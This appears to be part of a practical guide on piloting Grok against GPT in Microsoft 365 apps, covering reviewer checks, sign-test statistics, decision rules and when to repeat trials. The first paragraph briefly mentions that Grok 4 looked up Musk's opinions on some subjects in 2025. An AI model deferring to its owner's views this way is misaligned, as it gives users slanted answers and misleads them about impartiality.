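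Slanted wording can appear in any of the three. For example, a draft might say that one supplier "adjusted its pricing" while another "hit customers with an increase", when both raised prices by 6%. The reviewer can check for this by swapping the two names and rereading the passage. If it now seems unfair, the original wording was slanted. Since Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions on some subjects in 2025, Dana could include a few tasks that involve Musk's companies or their competitors.

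### How well people catch the mistakes

Reviewers may miss many errors, and people's own accounts of how they check aren't a reliable guide. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States, many of whom said they checked AI output, for instance by comparing it with other material online. But when researchers watched people build spreadsheets with AI for *TableTalk* (2025), the participants did very little testing, and evaluators later found formula errors in the results.

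*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of whether it helps to follow an AI agent's work as it happens. Sixteen people, mostly graduate students, each did one Excel task with an ordinary agent and one with an agent that paused at each step to explain its formula. Each task had five requirements. On average, the finished work met 50% of them with the ordinary agent and 53% with the agent that paused.

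Participants found 2.12 problems on average in sessions with pauses and 1.75 in sessions without. The researchers report no significance test for that difference, and with so few people it could easily be chance. There is better evidence that the pauses helped people understand the work, because participants gave significantly fuller explanations of what the agent had done. However, one participant trusted the step-by-step agent more and so felt less need to check thoroughly. For Dana's reviewers, the lesson is to ask what each formula does before accepting its result.

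Another AI model can help find mistakes, but its review shouldn't be the final check. *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets* (2025) reports a test in which 20 AI models examined a spreadsheet with 12 planted errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro found all 12, Grok 3 found nine and Copilot found four. Those models are old now, but a list of nine errors still looks complete to someone who doesn't know there are 12.

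Dana can test her reviewers in the same way. She can plant ten errors in a few documents outside the 60 tasks. If the reviewers find only six, they have probably missed many errors in the real answers too.

### What 60 tasks can and can't show

If the reviewers prefer Grok on 36 of the 60 tasks and GPT on 24, the difference could easily be luck.

To see why, imagine that the two models are equally good, so that each preference is like a coin toss. Sixty tosses give 30 heads on average, but most sets of 60 will be a little above or below that. The sign test calculates how often chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as the one observed. For 36 to 24, that is about 16% of the time, or roughly one trial in six, written as p = 0.16. The test is two-sided, so it counts uneven splits in favour of either model, because Dana didn't know beforehand which would win.

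By convention, researchers usually want p to be below 0.05 before they call a difference real. A result of 36 is too weak for that. If the reviewers preferred Grok on 40 tasks, p would be about 0.01, which is fairly strong evidence that they really do like its answers better. The lowest number that passes is 39. Dana can do the calculation in Excel:

`=2*(1-BINOM.DIST(35,60,0.5,TRUE))`

The 35 is one less than the winner's score, and the 60 is the number of tasks. If the reviewers have no preference on some tasks, she should leave those tasks out of both numbers.

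An inconclusive result doesn't show that the models are equal. If reviewers would prefer Grok on 60% of tasks in the long run, Dana would need about 200 tasks to have a good chance of detecting that preference. Even 200 may not be enough when models are close. Lv and colleagues couldn't tell whether Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5 was better on their 200 exam tasks. Results for a single app are weaker evidence, because with 20 tasks one model has to win at least 15 for the difference to be statistically significant.

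Tone needs a different calculation. If none of Grok's 60 answers is unprofessional, the true rate is probably low, but it needn't be zero. If one answer in 20 were unprofessional, each answer would have a 95% chance of being fine, and the chance that all 60 were fine would be 0.95^60, or a little under 5%. A rate much above one in 20 would therefore probably have shown up, but a lower one could easily have been missed. At a rate of 1%, more than half of such trials would find no unprofessional answers.

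The rule of three is a shortcut for this. When a problem hasn't appeared at all, three divided by the number of answers checked gives the highest rate that is still reasonably plausible. For 60 answers, that is 5%. A clean trial therefore fits Windows Central's expectation that Grok will stay professional in Copilot, but only weakly confirms it. To lower the limit to 1%, Dana would need 300 clean answers. This is practical because checking an answer's tone takes only a few seconds, and she can collect the extra answers from the pilot group's everyday work.

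### Deciding what to do with the result

Dana's team should agree on its rules before it sees any scores, or it will be tempted to choose rules that suit the result. These would be reasonable:

| Decision | Result that would justify it |
|---|---|
| Widen use | Reviewers prefer Grok on at least 39 of 60 tasks, or it clearly saves editing time, and it makes no more serious errors than GPT |
| Limit use | Grok does well on one kind of work and poorly on another, or is useful mainly as a second opinion |
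| End use | Grok makes clearly more serious errors, writes something offensive, or saves no time once checking is included |

Serious errors should count for more than preferences. If Grok wins 40 tasks but invents a contract clause in two of them, Dana shouldn't use it for contracts.

The administrator can limit Grok to chosen people, but a rule such as "slides only" works only if those people follow it.

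A result of 36 meets none of these conditions unless editing time or errors are decisive. The team could keep the pilot small and plan a larger trial with new tasks. It shouldn't add a few tasks at a time and stop as soon as p falls below 0.05, because repeated checks make a win by chance more likely.

### When to repeat the trial

The result applies to the models and instructions in use on the day of the trial. Office Watch's *Claude’s Opus 5 model in Microsoft 365 apps* notes that even a small change of model can produce a very different response to the same prompt. Three models ranked first in the CIAOPS series in September alone, although its tests use only one prompt and the latest scores were close, at 8.93, 8.78 and 8.69 out of 10.

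Dana should repeat the full trial when Microsoft announces a new version of Grok or replaces the model she compares it with. The GPT option changed three times between late September and late November, so a win over September's GPT is weak evidence of how Grok compares with December's. If repeating the full trial that often is too much work, she can do it only for changes that might alter the decision.

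Microsoft may also change Grok's version or its system prompt without telling customers. To catch that, Dana can rerun the same ten tasks every month and compare the answers with the saved ones. For each answer, she should record the date, the app, the exact request, the name shown in the menu and, if Microsoft discloses it, the model's version. Some differences are normal, but if several answers have new mistakes or a different tone, or if colleagues complain, she should run the full trial again.
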